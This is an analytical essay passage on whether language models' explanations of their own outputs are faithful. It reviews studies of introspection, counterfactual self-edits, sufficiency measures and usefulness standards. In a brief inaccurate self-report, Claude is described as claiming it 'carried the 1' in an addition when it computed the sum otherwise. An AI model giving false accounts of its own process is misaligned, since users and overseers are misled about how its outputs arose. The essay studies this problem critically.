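One argument for trusting self-explanations is that a model might have information about its own workings that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained both on the same results about Qwen's behaviour and compared their predictions about new cases, then did the same with results about Llama. If a model had special access to itself, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither did. The question isn't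 settled, because an earlier study found such an advantage for the same two models in a narrower test, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

They also used the explanations from CHIVE to train models to explain their own behaviour in open-ended prose. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors (a positive gain) but misled strong ones (a negative gain), because they made confident, specific claims about changed prompts that were often wrong. Whether an explanation is true of the model cannot depend on the reader in this way.

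*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* provides a more direct test, since the models had to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. The ten models ranged from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. They classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other.

Success rose with model size (correlation 0.87), by about 12 percentage points for each doubling. But this may also reflect knowledge of the task, since changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a short review would change the verdict of almost any competent classifier. Testing each model's edits on the other models would show how much of the success depends on self-knowledge, as the comparison of Llama's chain of thought across models did.

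### Enough information for which inputs?

Besides being true, an explanation may need to contain enough information to account for the output. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) calls this sufficiency and proves that it can depend on which inputs could occur and how often.

Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive and explains that the review contains the word "wonderful". The model actually classifies every review with that word as positive unless the word "not" comes immediately before it. On one website, 1% of the reviews that contain "wonderful" have "not" in front of it, so a review with the word has a 99% chance of being classified as positive. On another website, the share is 30%, so the chance is only 70%. The explanation is almost sufficient for the first website but not for the second, although the model is the same.

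The assumed distribution plays the same role here as the background knowledge K in Pr(E|A,K). K includes what kinds of review the reader expects, so two readers can disagree about how probable the explanation makes the output without either being mistaken. The explanation's truth doesn't depend on K. If the word "wonderful" led the model to classify this review as positive, it did so whichever website the reader has in mind.

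Nguyen and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by having the model generate alternative inputs that fit its explanation. They regard these inputs as showing the model's own beliefs about possible inputs. Their measure, SCSuff, agrees with more targeted tests where both apply. On this measure, the explanations were generally insufficient, and larger models did only slightly better, if at all. This is compatible with the strong effect of size on models' ability to change their own classifications, because an edit can change an output without revealing everything the output depended on. However, the model may generate hardly any reviews with "not wonderful" while the reader sees them every day, so an explanation that is sufficient by this measure may still be insufficient for the reader.

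### Are these texts explanations at all?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Advait Sarkar argues that the reasons a language model gives for its output are not explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. He proposes calling them "exoplanations" and thinks they can still be valuable for encouraging critical thinking.

The story about carrying illustrates his view well. But a text can accurately describe a process that did not produce it, as the imagined explanation of the Dallas answer would have done. The way models learn to explain themselves is a reason not to assume their self-explanations are true, but it does not show that all of them are false. It therefore seems better to call them potential explanations until someone has tested them.

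Claude's account correctly works out the sum, which is what a child who asks why 36 + 59 is 95 wants to see. In the terms of Hempel's distinction, it gives good reasons for believing that the answer is 95. One could also defend the account on these grounds, since people usually want reasons of this kind. But the researchers asked how Claude got the answer, and Claude made a false claim about what it had done. "You can check this by carrying the 1" would have given the same reasons without the false claim. The difference matters more for the applicant whom a bank rejects, because a sound reason for rejecting her may not be the reason the classifier rejected her.

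A third position is to judge self-explanations by what they allow people to do. Hong and Roth take this position in their second study, and *Self-CTRL* also adopts it. This standard allows comparisons between very different kinds of explanation, such as a quoted sentence and a chain of thought. Hong and Roth present it as a standard of usefulness, and in their first study they expressly deny that helpful explanations must be faithful to the model's internal process.

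### Can successful prediction replace truth?

If a positive gain were enough to make an explanation correct, Llama's chain of thought would correctly explain two other models' answers. Requiring a positive gain would rule out the two-route account as correct, because people already expect Claude to add small numbers correctly, and learning about the routes would not change their predictions for ordinary sums.

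A successful prediction is still evidence that an explanation is true, and it is stronger evidence when rival explanations predict something different. Suppose someone gives Claude's account, that it carries digits, an 80% chance of being true and the two-route explanation 20%. Fifty more correct sums would barely change those figures, because both explanations predict correct answers. Now suppose that disrupting the last digits would have a 90% chance of leaving the estimate intact if Claude uses two routes, but only a 10% chance if it carries. If the estimate survived, the probability that Claude carries would fall from 80% to 31%. A second, independent test with the same probabilities and result would lower it to about 5%.

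How well correct predictions show that an explanation is true also depends on what the explanation claims. "The names 'max' and 'min' led Gemma to misstate the range" is a claim about how Gemma responds to those names rather than others. Changing the names tests almost all of that claim, so it could hardly predict the results well and still be false. "I carried the 1" is a claim about an internal step. It could predict every sum correctly and still be false, and only tests of the model's internals can rule that out. An explanation that correctly predicted the result of every possible intervention would be hard to call false, but only because it would correctly describe the model's causal structure.
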